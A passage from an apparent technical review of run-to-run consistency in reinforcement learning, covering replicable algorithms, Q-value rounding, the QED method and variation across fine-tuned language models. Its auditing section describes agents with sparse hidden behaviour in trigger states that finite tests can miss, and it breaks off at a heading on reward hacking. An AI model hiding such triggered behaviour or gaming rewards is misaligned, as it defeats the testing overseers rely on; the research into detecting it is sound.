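| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

On the states of the five-job task, these networks would score as perfectly consistent on every action-level measure. But with seven jobs, one network always succeeds and two always fail. Testing more five-job states would not have revealed this difference, because the model checker had already covered all of them. A developer would have to test states outside the original task, for example by changing the taxi's count of completed jobs and comparing the networks' next actions. R requires this kind of intervention.

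The experiment doesn't show that the different feature rankings caused the networks to diverge. Gross and colleagues did not report whether networks with the same ranking also diverged when the number of jobs rose. The networks also learned by imitation from a fixed set of examples, whereas ordinary agents can diverge because they collect different data.

Gross and colleagues also combined the five networks by having them vote on each action. The combined policy completed six and seven jobs with certainty but never completed eight, although network 2 alone sometimes did. A policy that picked the right network's action at each step could complete even ten jobs with certainty, so the action with the most votes was wrong in at least one state.

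## Theory: when two training runs must produce the same policy

The measures described so far compare agents after training. Learning theorists have instead designed algorithms that provably return the same policy when rerun on new data. This guarantee often requires much more data or computation, and in its standard form it covers only runs that share a random seed.

### Replicability

An algorithm is *ρ-replicable* if two runs that share their internal randomness but see fresh data return exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ:

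Pr[A(S1; r) = A(S2; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

S1 and S2 are independent samples from the same source, and r is the internal randomness, which in practice comes from a seed. A researcher who publishes the seed lets others check the result with their own data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced this definition in *Reproducibility in Learning*. They first called the property "reproducibility" and later switched to "replicability" to follow the Association for Computing Machinery's terminology.

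In reinforcement learning, the output is a policy and the data are the agent's experience. The initial weights and exploratory choices are part of the internal randomness, but the environment determines which state follows an action, so two runs with the same seed can see different data if the environment is random. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) adapts the definition to policies, and its theorems require the two runs to choose the same action in every state. This is strict, because policies that differ in one state out of a million count as different even if neither agent ever reaches that state. The theorems also require the policy's return to be within ε of the best possible, which rules out algorithms that always output the same useless policy.

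### Rounding to a shared random grid

Two runs with different data will almost never compute exactly the same number, so a replicable algorithm has to discard small differences. Ordinary rounding doesn't do this reliably. If the true value lies on a rounding boundary, such as 0.515, the two runs' estimates will fall on opposite sides of it about half the time, however much data they collect. Impagliazzo and colleagues avoid this by shifting all the boundaries by a random offset, which both runs share because they use the same seed.

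Suppose two runs estimate the value of an action at 0.512 and 0.518, and the bins of the grid are 0.1 wide. If the offset puts boundaries at 0.43 and 0.53, both estimates round to the middle of that bin, 0.48. If it puts a boundary at 0.515, the first rounds to 0.465 and the second to 0.565. The boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere within a stretch of 0.1, so the probability that it separates the estimates is

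0.006 / 0.1 = 6%.

With a shared offset, the probability that the two runs' rounded values differ is the gap between their estimates divided by the bin width. If each run drew its own offset, the rounded values would almost always differ, even if the estimates were identical.

Rounding also reduces accuracy, since it can move an estimate by up to half a bin, here 0.05. Narrower bins reduce this error but make mismatches more likely, so reducing both requires more data. To cut the mismatch probability from 6% to 0.6% with the same bins, the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its size. This takes 100 times as much data, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no replicable algorithm can avoid this kind of increase, even when it only has to decide whether a coin favours heads or tails. If the bias is at least τ,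 an ordinary test needs on the order of 1/τ² flips, and a ρ-replicable test needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²).

### Two goals in a gridworld

Eaton and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a gridworld, where an agent moves from square to square towards one of two goals. Only the goals give a reward, and the agent slips to one side of its chosen direction 30% of the time. Ordinary phased Q-learning produced one policy more likely to reach the left goal and another more likely to reach the right one. Both policies may be nearly optimal, but Eaton and colleagues point out that this is often hard to tell in practice.

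Their alternative, *replicable phased value iteration*, uses a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, so the agent doesn't have to explore. It works as follows:

1. Set every Q-value to 0.
2. For each state and action, draw m next states from the simulator and average their values, where a state's value is its highest current Q-value.
3. Round each average to the shared random grid.
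4. Set the new Q-value to the reward plus γ times the rounded average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then return the greedy policy.

Both runs start with identical Q-values. When a round starts with identical Q-values, the runs estimate the same averages from different samples, and rounding will probably make the results identical again. When it does, the next round also starts with identical Q-values, so small differences cannot grow from round to round as they do in ordinary training.

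This is difficult because every average has to match. A board with 25 squares and four actions has 100 state-action pairs. If each had an independent 6% chance of a mismatch, all 100 would match in only about 0.2% of rounds. To keep the overall probability of a mismatch near ρ, the algorithm must limit the probability for each pair to about ρ/100, which multiplies the samples needed for each pair by about 100².

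Eaton and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs at most on the order of log²(1/ε) · S²A²/ρ² times as many samples as the ordinary version, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the 25-square board and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 250,000, ignoring the logarithm and constants. Replicability becomes harder to achieve as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because distant rewards matter more and the algorithm needs narrower bins.

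Eaton and colleagues ran the algorithm 150 times on their gridworld with different samples and counted how many runs ended with exactly the same Q-values. In practice, reaching their target of 80% took orders of magnitude less data than the theoretical bound. Even with little data, the runs produced only a small set of different results, and more data removed the remaining differences. This test was harder than comparing policies, since different Q-values can give the same greedy policy.

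### Exploration and cheaper guarantees

Without a simulator, the agent's own choices determine which states it learns about. Eaton and colleagues based their exploration algorithm on R-max, which treats a state-action pair as highly rewarding until the agent has tried it often enough to count as "known". If the threshold were fixed at 1,000 tries, a pair tried 1,000 times in one run and 999 times in the other would become known in only one of them. The replicable version draws the threshold at random from a range and uses the same threshold in both runs. Like the grid's random offset, this makes it less likely that a small difference between runs changes the result. The number of samples in the algorithm's guarantee grows with S⁷A⁷, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

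Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduced the number of samples needed to S²A for tasks whose episodes are short compared with the number of states. They showed that exploration doesn't have to be replicable as long as the two runs agree on which states are worth planning for. Their algorithm then chooses actions for all these states jointly, which takes fewer samples than making each choice replicable separately. Some of its steps have no known fast implementation, but a version that runs efficiently needs about S³A samples.

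Correlating random choices also helps when a simulator is available. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (Karbasi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives one algorithm that matches the S³A³ sample total of replicable phased value iteration, and a second that reduces it to S²A² by correlating the random choices for different state-action pairs. The second algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

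The table compares how the sample requirements grow. The last column gives the values of the formula for 100 states and four actions. These values leave out constants and the effects of ρ, accuracy and episode length, so they don't show how many samples a real task would take.

| Algorithm | Data source | Growth | 100 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary algorithms | Either | SA | 400 |
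| Replicable phased value iteration | Simulator | S³A³ | 64 million |
| Correlated random choices | Simulator | S²A² | 160,000 |
| Replicable R-max | Exploration | S⁷A⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Joint choice of actions | Exploration | S²A | 40,000 |
| Joint choice, efficient version | Exploration | S³A | 4 million |

Better algorithms can't entirely eliminate the extra samples that replicability requires. Hopkins and colleagues proved that any replicable algorithm that has to explore needs at least on the order of S² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. When states greatly outnumber actions, this is more than ordinary learning requires.

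### Tasks with too many states to list

These algorithms keep a separate entry for each state, which is impossible for a game played from screen images. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* extends the guarantee to tasks in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d numerical features of each state-action pair. The Q-value is then a weighted sum of the features, so the algorithm can round d weights instead of a value for every state.

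It estimates the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights and always has a single best solution. Two large samples from the same source therefore give similar weights, and rounding can make them identical. Neural networks do not guarantee this, as the experiments by Kwok and colleagues showed.

With exploration, the proof requires a number of episodes on the order of

d⁵⁶ H⁶² log⁵(1/δ) / (ε⁴⁴ρ²),

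where H is the number of steps in an episode and δ is the permitted probability of missing the accuracy target. Even with two features and two steps, d⁵⁶H⁶² is about 3 × 10³⁵. This is an amount of data that the authors could prove sufficient, and much less may be enough. The bound for listed states fell from S⁷A⁷ to S²A within two years, and they ask whether a similar improvement is possible here.

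They also tested a related algorithm on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained it 100 times on random subsets of a fixed collection of recordings, rounded the weights to bins 0.2 wide, and measured the largest share of runs whose rounded weights were identical. A fraction of the recordings was enough to make training replicable, and settings in which more runs agreed also tended to have high returns. The strength of the ridge penalty made little difference.

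The CartPole experiment doesn't test the enormous exploration bound, because its agents learned from recorded data and never explored. Their training sets also overlapped, since they were large subsets of one collection, which makes agreement easier than it would be with entirely fresh data. The features were fixed in advance, whereas neural networks, like those in the researchers' Atari experiments, learn their own.

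### Replicable algorithms can still have a low R

Replicability concerns runs that share a seed but use different data, while R concerns runs that differ in seed and other incidental choices. An algorithm can therefore be replicable and still produce different policies under different seeds.

Suppose the two goals in the gridworld are almost equally good. The random offset might then determine which has the higher value after rounding. All runs with one seed would head left, and all runs with another right. Ten agents trained with ten different seeds could split 5–5 on the starting square, for an R of 0.70, even though the algorithm is replicable.

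If the environment is deterministic and the seed controls all of the algorithm's randomness, two runs with the same seed see the same data and return the same policy. The deterministic version of DQN built by Nagarajan and colleagues therefore satisfies the replicability condition in Breakout with ρ = 0, although its scores varied widely when the initial weights changed.

Karbasi and colleagues also define *approximate replicability*, which is much closer to interventional robustness. The two runs use independent internal randomness, and their action probabilities must, with high probability, be close in every state. Because the policies don't have to be identical, the number of samples needed grows only with SA, as in ordinary learning.

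Their algorithm achieves this with a stochastic policy that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(λQ), where λ controls how strongly the agent prefers higher Q-values. If an agent estimates the Q-value of moving left at 10.2, and its estimate for firing rises from 10.1 to 10.3, a greedy policy switches from always moving left to always firing. With λ = 1 and only these two actions, the stochastic policy's probability of firing rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

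If five agents fired with the lower probability and five with the higher, R would be almost 1 when calculated from full action probabilities, but would average about 0.72 when calculated from one action per agent. This is because the algorithm makes the agents' policies similar, but their individual actions can still differ.

Another approach limits how many different policies an algorithm can return across seeds. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call an algorithm *list replicable* if, with high probability, its policy comes from a short list that depends only on the task. They point out that a ρ-replicable algorithm may still produce exponentially many policies, because each seed can lead to a different one.

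Such long lists often come from near-ties between actions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two almost equally good actions at each of H steps. Choosing the action with the higher estimated value each time can produce any of 2^H policies, over a million for 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues instead put the actions in a fixed order and take the first one whose estimated value is within a small random tolerance of the best. If both actions are within the tolerance at every step, every run produces the same policy, which always takes the first action. On CartPole and two other control tasks, a larger tolerance made returns vary less between 25 runs but also lowered them.

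A short list puts a floor under R. If N greedy agents have policies from a list of k, the entropy of their votes can't exceed log2 k, so in every state

R ≥ 1 − log2 k / log2 N.

For ten agents and two policies, R is at least 0.70, whatever the researcher changes in the game. With ten or more policies on the list, the lower bound is 0 or less, so it guarantees nothing. The lists in the theorems are usually longer than ten policies. With a simulator, their maximum length is about SAH, which is 2,000 for a 25-square board with four actions and 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better on every task if it has to be very accurate and reliable.

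### What a finite list of tests can miss

If training doesn't guarantee identical policies, a developer has to test for differences. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) show in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* that this can take a very large number of tests. In their setting, an auditor knows that an agent has one of C near-optimal policies and wants to find out which. The auditor can pick any state and see the exact probability that the agent would choose each action there.

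The proof makes two assumptions. First, the candidates must differ enough in how often they visit each state and take each action there. Second, the differences must be sparse, meaning that in any one state, all but at most b candidates respond in the same way. If all candidates are equally likely at the start, the probability that the auditor identifies the right one after q queries is at most

(qb + 1) / C.

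This follows from counting. Each query can single out at most b candidates, so q queries can single out at most qb. If the agent's policy is not among those, the auditor cannot distinguish between the remaining candidates and has to guess.

In one example, the agent enters one of C corridors at random. Every action earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Each candidate policy presses an unusual button in one corridor and behaves normally in the others. With 1,024 corridors, an auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the policy. The "exponentially" in the paper's title means exponentially in the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates roughly doubles the number of queries.

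Auditing can be easy even when there are many good policies. An 8 × 8 gridworld has 3,432 shortest paths from one corner to the opposite one, but an auditor can identify the agent's path with 14 queries by asking for its move at each step along the path. The differences between these paths aren't sparse, since half start by moving right and half start by moving down.

Auditing gets harder when the auditor sees only sampled actions. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons with equal probability, except that in one of 64 possible trigger states it presses the first button 52% of the time. Under the scaling that Shihab and colleagues derive, detecting this difference takes on the order of 160,000 samples. If the probability in the trigger state is 58%, it takes about 10,000.

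Researchers measure R on a finite list of states and interventions, so they can miss differences of this kind. Suppose ten agents in the corridor example each behave unusually in a different one of the 1,024 corridors, and a researcher tests 100 corridors at random. There is about a 36% chance that R is 1 in all 100, although no two agents have the same policy. Even if the researcher tested every corridor, the average R would be 0.999. That average is accurate, since the agents agree almost everywhere, but it would not be reassuring if the unusual button were dangerous. The lowest values of R and the states in which they occur would be more informative.

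The theorem still allows a random sample of states to show fairly precisely how often agents agree in states of that kind, but the sample can't establish that they agree in all of them. Shihab and colleagues don't show that ordinary training produces such well-hidden differences. Many of the agents in the Atari experiment disagreed in most of the altered states, so a few tests would have revealed the disagreement. Sparse differences are a greater concern for pipelines whose agents agree in every test. A developer who knows where a disagreement would be dangerous can test those states directly, while a longer list of arbitrary interventions may still miss them.

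## Training methods designed to make runs agree

The proofs for replicable algorithms in learning theory don't cover neural networks that learn their own features. Two recent methods are designed to make separate training runs of such networks agree in practice, without a guarantee that they will. One rounds Q-values to remove small differences between runs. The other makes policies more random in states where Q-values would probably differ between runs. In experiments with each method, researchers varied how much the runs agreed and measured how return changed. This tests the link between consistency and performance more directly than comparing unrelated algorithms does.

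### Rounding a network's Q-values

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* applies rounding to PQN, a simplified relative of DQN that learns from several games at once and has no replay buffer. The theoretical method rounds the weights, but the researchers feared unforeseen effects in a deep network, so they rounded the network's outputs, the Q-values, to multiples of 0.4 instead.

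Suppose one run assigns a value of 2.1 to doing nothing and 2.0 to moving left, while another assigns the reverse. Greedy agents from these runs choose different actions. After rounding, all four values are 2.0, and if the software breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, both agents do nothing. They agree only because doing nothing is listed first. Zhang and colleagues also rely on list order when they take the first action whose value is close enough to the best.

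Rounding can also fail to remove a small difference. For example, 2.19 and 2.21 are 0.02 apart but round to 2.0 and 2.4. The theoretical algorithms make this unlikely by using a random offset that both runs share. The PQN runs used a fixed grid and different seeds, so no proof applies to them. However, the experiment tests agreement between seeds, which is closer to what R measures.

The researchers trained 15 runs of each of four versions: ordinary PQN, PQN with weight decay (regularisation that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero), PQN with rounding, and PQN with both. Each run lasted 10 million steps in Ms. Pac-Man or Breakout. They averaged each run's last 20 returns and calculated pairwise action agreement on recordings of expert play that no agent had trained on.

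Across the four versions, average agreement ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 in Ms. Pac-Man and from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 in Breakout. Agents choosing at random would agree 11% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 25% of the time in Breakout, so the lowest values were not far above chance. Weight decay alone did not produce high agreement. Rounding alone did, but the agents' return in Breakout was low, so they often agreed on bad actions. With both, agreement stayed high and return was within the baseline's range of variation.

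Rounding can do this much damage because a single action rarely changes a Q-value by much. PQN's discount factor was 0.99, so an agent that expects a return of 10 loses only 0.1 by delaying all its rewards by one step. Rounding to multiples of 0.4 makes two values that close together equal about three times out of four. The agent then has no preference between moving now and moving later, and if it puts off moving at every step, the ball goes past the paddle.

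Rounding also reduces policy churn, the frequent switching of greedy actions during training. Churn leads an agent to try different actions, so reducing it also reduces exploration. To compensate, the researchers lengthened the period over which the agent phases out most of its random actions, from 10% of training to 25% in Ms. Pac-Man and 30% in Breakout. They see this change as an advantage because a developer can control deliberate exploration but not churn. The adjustment also suggests that adding rounding to an existing pipeline will require some retuning.

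Some of the extra agreement may come from agents taking the same default action when actions are tied. Ties can't explain all of the extra agreement in the combined version, because agents that mostly took the default action would not match ordinary PQN's return. Counting how often the agents had ties would show how much they contribute.

### Setting randomness by disagreement

Hussing and colleagues base their method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), on the *Boltzmann policy*, the kind of stochastic policy that Karbasi and colleagues used for approximate replicability. This policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the *temperature* α takes the place of 1/λ. The policy is almost uniform at high temperatures and nearly greedy at low ones. QED, however, chooses a separate temperature for each state.

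If a developer had the policy from another run, training could pull the new policy towards it. Often there is no such policy, or producing one would cost a second round of training. Hussing and colleagues therefore pull every run towards the same reference, a uniform policy that gives all actions equal probability. Policies that stay close to this reference also stay close to one another. A strong pull in every state would make the agents useless, so the theory makes it strong only where two runs disagree:

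α(s) = max(α_min, Δ(s)/κ).

Here Δ(s) is the largest difference between the two runs' Q-values for any action in state s, κ sets how much divergence to tolerate, and α_min keeps the temperature above zero. Hussing and colleagues prove that under this rule the KL divergence between the two Boltzmann policies is at most 2κ in every state.

The proof is short. For any action, the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' probabilities is

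log(π1/π2) = (Q1 − Q2)/α + log(Z2/Z1),

where Z is the sum of exp(Q/α) over all actions, by which each run divides to make its probabilities add up to 1. The term (Q1 − Q2)/α can't exceed Δ/α. Each part of the sum Z2 is at most exp(Δ/α) times the matching part of Z1, so log(Z2/Z1) can't exceed Δ/α either. The KL divergence is an average of these log ratios and is therefore at most 2Δ/α. The rule makes Δ/α no larger than κ, which gives the limit of 2κ.

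If one run rates two actions at 1.0 and 0.9 and another rates them at 0.9 and 1.0, greedy agents from the two runs always disagree. The table shows the results for Boltzmann policies at three temperatures, with κ = Δ/α.

| Temperature | Probability of a run's preferred action | KL divergence | Proven limit (2κ) | Chance that one action from each run matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 10 | 20 | 0.01% |
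| 0.1 | 73% | 0.46 | 2 | 39% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 | 50% |

At a temperature of 1, the two agents' policies are almost identical, but the agents still choose different actions half the time. QED is designed to make policies similar, which does not guarantee that individual actions will match. If a developer removed the randomness after training by always taking the top-rated action, the two agents would again disagree every time.

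The randomness does little harm here because the two actions are almost equally good. Suppose there is also a third action, which has an estimated value of 0 in both runs because it loses a life. The agents would almost never take it at a temperature of 0.1, but would take it 16% of the time at a temperature of 1.

High temperatures would therefore do lasting harm if the disagreement never went away. A second theorem covers this. It considers two runs that repeatedly update their Q-values with the same temperatures and a perfect model of the environment. After t updates, the error in each run's Q-values is at most

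γ^t E + γ α_min log A (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ) + (D log A/κ) t γ^t,

where E is the run's initial error, D is the initial disagreement between the runs, and A is the number of actions. The terms with E and D eventually vanish, because the disagreement shrinks with every update and the temperature falls with it. The middle term remains, since the temperature never drops below α_min.

The formula also suggests why strict consistency can slow learning. With γ = 0.99, four actions, and D equal to κ, the last term is about 51 after 100 updates and 0.06 after 1,000. Halving κ doubles both values. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

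### Two critics in place of two runs

In practice, a training run has no access to another run's Q-values. Many algorithms for robot control already train two *critics*, networks that estimate Q-values from the same data, because comparing them helps to prevent overestimation. QED uses the disagreement between the two critics as a stand-in for the disagreement between two runs. It sets the temperature in a state as follows:

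1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. For each action, calculate the absolute difference between the critics' Q-values.
3. Combine the eight differences into an *expectile*, an average that here gives differences above it nine times the weight of those below it.
4. Divide the expectile by k times the number of action dimensions, where k plays the part of κ.
5. If the result lies outside the range from α_min to 0.2, move it to the nearest end of the range.

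If the critics differ by 0.1 on seven of the actions and by 0.5 on the eighth, the expectile is 0.325, between the mean of 0.15 and the maximum of 0.5. The theory requires the maximum over all possible actions, but Hussing and colleagues avoid searching for it because the search tends to find actions on which the critics have almost no data. For a robot with six action dimensions, k = 0.4 gives a temperature of 0.135. Setting k = 0.2 would give 0.27, but the temperature is capped at 0.2.

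SAC's usual automatic temperature tuning sets the lower limit, so QED behaves like ordinary SAC when the critics agree. Without this limit, an agent in a task with rare rewards might stop exploring too soon. Both critics' estimates could start near zero, and their agreement could lower the temperature before the agent had found any reward.

These steps depart from the theorem in three ways. The upper limit takes effect when disagreement is large, which is when the theorem requires the most randomness. The proof assumes that both runs share one temperature, but here each run sets its own, so two runs with identical Q-values could still have different policies. The robots also choose continuous actions from bell curves, while the proof covers Boltzmann policies over a finite list of actions. The limit of 2κ therefore explains the design but does not guarantee anything about the trained agents.

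Hussing and colleagues examined ten ordinary runs on each of 18 tasks to check whether disagreement between two critics in one run can stand in for disagreement between runs. Early disagreement between a run's critics explained 77% of the variation between tasks in how much Q-values differed across runs (R² = 0.77). This supports using the critics to tell which tasks produce disagreement between runs. But QED sets a temperature for each state within a task, and the comparison between tasks doesn't show whether the critics disagree in the same states as separate runs do. Two critics in one run also learn from the same experience, so if the agent has never visited part of a maze, both may be wrong about it in the same way, while a run that did go there has quite different Q-values.

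### Consistency and return on 18 control tasks

A higher temperature can also make learning unstable. Hussing and colleagues show this in a single-state task where an agent picks a number between −5 and 5 and earns the most reward near −2 and 2. They gave the agent data only for numbers between −3 and 0 and did not let it collect more. At a fixed temperature of 0.1, it learned to pick numbers near −2. At 0.15, its policy spread to numbers for which it had no data, its critics overestimated their value, and the policy moved away from both high-reward areas.

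They therefore added QED to two algorithms that protect against this problem. One was SAC with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The other was MAD-SAC, which also trains its critics on data generated by a learned model of the environment. The 18 tasks involved simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a four-legged robot. They trained each method with ten seeds per task, for two million steps per run, and tested each final policy over 20 episodes.

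Without QED, both algorithms earned high returns, but the KL divergences between their runs were very large. QED reduced the divergence about a hundredfold and, with a well-chosen k, did not lower return. This is strong evidence that return is a poor indicator of how consistent a pipeline's runs are.

Lower values of k made policies more similar but eventually reduced return. Bringing the KL divergence below 1 required a small k, which reduced each algorithm's return by up to 5%. Part of this loss came from slower learning, because the agents kept exploring until their critics agreed. Longer training might recover some of it. Hussing and colleagues recommend starting with the largest k that clearly reduces divergence and lowering it only if consistency matters more than training time.

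QED also made MAD-SAC's returns more consistent, narrowing the 95% confidence interval for their interquartile mean by up to half. (Hussing and colleagues call this width variance.) SAC's returns did not become more consistent. Its losses in performance often came from individual runs that became unstable and failed to learn, which spreads the scores out. Returns can therefore vary even when policies are similar on average, at least when that average masks a few failed runs.

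On one task, making a one-legged robot hop, consistency and return improved together. Returns on this task usually vary widely between runs, but with MAD-SAC and k = 0.2, all ten runs reached the same level of performance. QED raised the average return. The extra randomness may have helped the robots explore, so this result doesn't show that consistency itself improved performance.

### Whether the agents are just more random

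One objection to these results is that QED adds randomness, which by itself lowers KL divergence. A tenfold increase in the policies' standard deviation would reduce KL divergence a hundredfold, even if each run's preferred actions stayed the same.

The distance between the agents' actions helps to show whether the agents agree more or only act more randomly, because randomness alone would not reduce it. For example, if two policies for a single joint have centres 0.5 apart and their standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the KL divergence falls from 12.5 to 0.5, but the typical distance between their actions grows from 0.52 to 0.87. If the agents always took the action at the centre, the distance would stay at 0.5.

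Hussing and colleagues found that QED substantially reduced the total distance between the MAD-SAC agents' actions over 100 steps, and that stricter settings reduced it further, though they did not report confidence intervals for this result. The centres of the policies must therefore have moved closer together. The distances would also shrink if all the robots moved less, but robots that barely moved would be unlikely to keep their returns on tasks such as running.

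For example, the running robot started differently in each of the three ordinary runs, but it started with a wide jump in all three runs under QED.

### Agreement in altered states remains untested

Neither experiment measured agreement after an intervention. The PQN study used states from expert play, and Hussing and colleagues used states that their own trained agents reached. A robot that reliably opens with a wide jump may still react differently to a shove after every retraining.

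There is little reason to assume that QED's benefits extend to such states. Its temperature influences the policy only through states that come up in training. After training, the policy network determines what the robot does in an unfamiliar position, and nothing in the method makes separate networks generalise in the same way. A researcher could test this by changing one joint's angle in the simulator, giving all ten policies the altered position, and comparing their action distributions.

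Rounding still applies in unfamiliar states, because the software rounds Q-values whenever the agent acts. It would still remove many near-ties between actions, but it would not help if an altered screen made one network rate an action several points higher than another network did. It could also raise agreement for a bad reason, if an unfamiliar screen produced similar Q-values for every action and all the agents defaulted to the first one. PQN's actions come from a fixed list, so a researcher could calculate R for rounded agents in an editable version of Breakout and check both their choices and their scores.

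The range of tasks is also narrow. The rounding experiment covered two Atari games, and the QED experiments used only simulated robots. Hussing and colleagues report a sharper trade-off between return and similarity in tasks with more action dimensions, where the KL divergence often stayed above 1, a value they consider an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. They also found that critics can take a long time to agree, and it isn't yet clear when a developer should expect agreement.

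### When differences between runs are useful

Hussing and colleagues note that many tasks have several valid strategies, and leave open when training should preserve this diversity. Keeping it can help when a developer trains several agents and uses the best. If final scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In the Breakout experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, runs with different initial weights averaged 108.6 points with a standard deviation of 47.4, so the best of ten should score about 180. Halving the standard deviation without raising the average would lower that best score to about 145.

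Diversity can also reveal alternatives. A developer whose robots all start with a wide jump may never learn that walking would put less strain on the joints, and the return won't show this if the reward doesn't include joint wear. Consistency is more valuable once the developer has chosen a behaviour and other people or software rely on it.

At that point the developer has a policy to imitate and no longer needs a uniform reference. The framework behind QED allows any reference policy π0, and the best regularised policy gives each action a probability proportional to

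π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Suppose the old agent fires 90% of the time and moves left 10% of the time. If retraining gives both actions equal Q-values, the new agent keeps those proportions. If moving left now has a Q-value 0.1 higher than firing and α is 0.1, the new agent moves left 23% of the time. The new agent changes its behaviour where there is evidence for a change and otherwise acts like the old one. A developer could therefore let early runs differ, choose the best of them, and keep later versions close to it. However, later versions may also inherit the chosen agent's mistakes, especially in states where new training data are too scarce to correct them.

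## Run-to-run differences in fine-tuned language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The network gives every possible token a probability, and software samples one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. When comparing models, treating a whole answer as one action is usually more useful, because two answers can share few words and still mean the same thing.

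Developers pretrain a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers, so its training data don't depend on what it does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. As with a game-playing agent, the model's behaviour affects its training data, which in turn change its behaviour.

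Both methods involve incidental choices. The seed determines the order of the prompts or examples, and in reinforcement learning it also affects which answers the model samples. Many developers keep the pretrained weights fixed and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, some of which start at random values. The pretrained weights are usually the same in every run, so fine-tuned models start out much more alike than game-playing agents do.

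### Reinforcement learning with three seeds

Two 2026 studies, each with three seeds per setting, suggest quite different amounts of variation between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. With a reward for passing every test, its accuracy averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. With a reward that ignored tests with large inputs, the figures were 61.7% and 0.5 points.

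The rates of each kind of failure varied more than accuracy did. When the reward covered every test, 49.0% of programs for hard problems crashed or gave a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and 8.7% ran out of time or memory, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. These rates aren't strictly comparable with the accuracy figures. More than half of the programs for hard problems failed, so an accuracy of 62% must include easier problems too. Averaging over more problems reduces noise.

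In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8B model to read a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before deciding, and they measured how much its decision depended on the content of that reasoning. For the original model, replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3% of decisions, while keeping only the first half changed 27.7%. The difference, 0.126, is the *dependence gap*. A negative gap means keeping half of the reasoning changed more decisions than the filler did.

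They then trained the model with two rewards, one for correct decisions only and one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056, but the three runs without the bonus span 0.180. A researcher who trained only one model with each reward could have ended up with any of nine pairings, of which six favour the bonus, two favour the plain reward, and one is a tie. When Mendi and Bent tested all six gaps over individual conversations, each was statistically significant, including the negative one. As with R, more test cases can't make up for too few training runs. Mendi and Bent published the gap for each seed but not the accuracy, so readers can't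 tell which of the two was more stable.

### Twenty runs of one pipeline

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to reach a target. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model on correct solutions and some examples that admit failure, then ran reinforcement learning from this model 20 times, rewarding only solved puzzles.

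The runs solved between 34% and 49% of the test puzzles, but the share of wrong answers in which the model admitted failure ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation was 18.5 percentage points for admitting failure and 4.7 for solving puzzles, a ratio of 3.9 (95% interval 2.6 to 5.5). Both rates were far from 0% and 100%, so a floor or ceiling can't explain the difference in spread. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so choosing the run that solved the most puzzles would not have given a developer a model that reliably admits its mistakes.

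Tiny differences were enough to cause this variation. In one test, Feng and colleagues fixed the seed and data and changed only how the software divided each batch of calculations, which affects rounding. Across six such runs, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with the same division gave identical results, as in the deterministic version of DQN.

The runs could also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, with different random sampling of answers each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments outside reinforcement learning, a small change late in training had little effect. The results may differ because each newly sampled answer in Feng and colleagues' tests also changed the data the model learned from.

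The pattern also appeared in a second model family, on a second task and in larger models, although the larger models' solve rates also varied more. It was weaker with PPO and did not appear in every family. In three runs of the Phi-4 model, the rate of admitting failure stayed high while the solve rate varied substantially.

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting policy on wrong answers, which is close to using an existing policy as the reference in QED. In the 1.5B model, the penalty cut the standard deviation across runs in how often the model admitted failure from 18.9 to 8.9 points (measured on a fresh sample of answers), but it also lowered the solve rate. Slower learning explained part of the reduction, because the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at an earlier checkpoint with the same average solve rate.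 In a 7B model, the penalty cut the standard deviation from 28 to 9 points, and the solve rate rose by about 7 points.

### Reward hacking in some runs but not others

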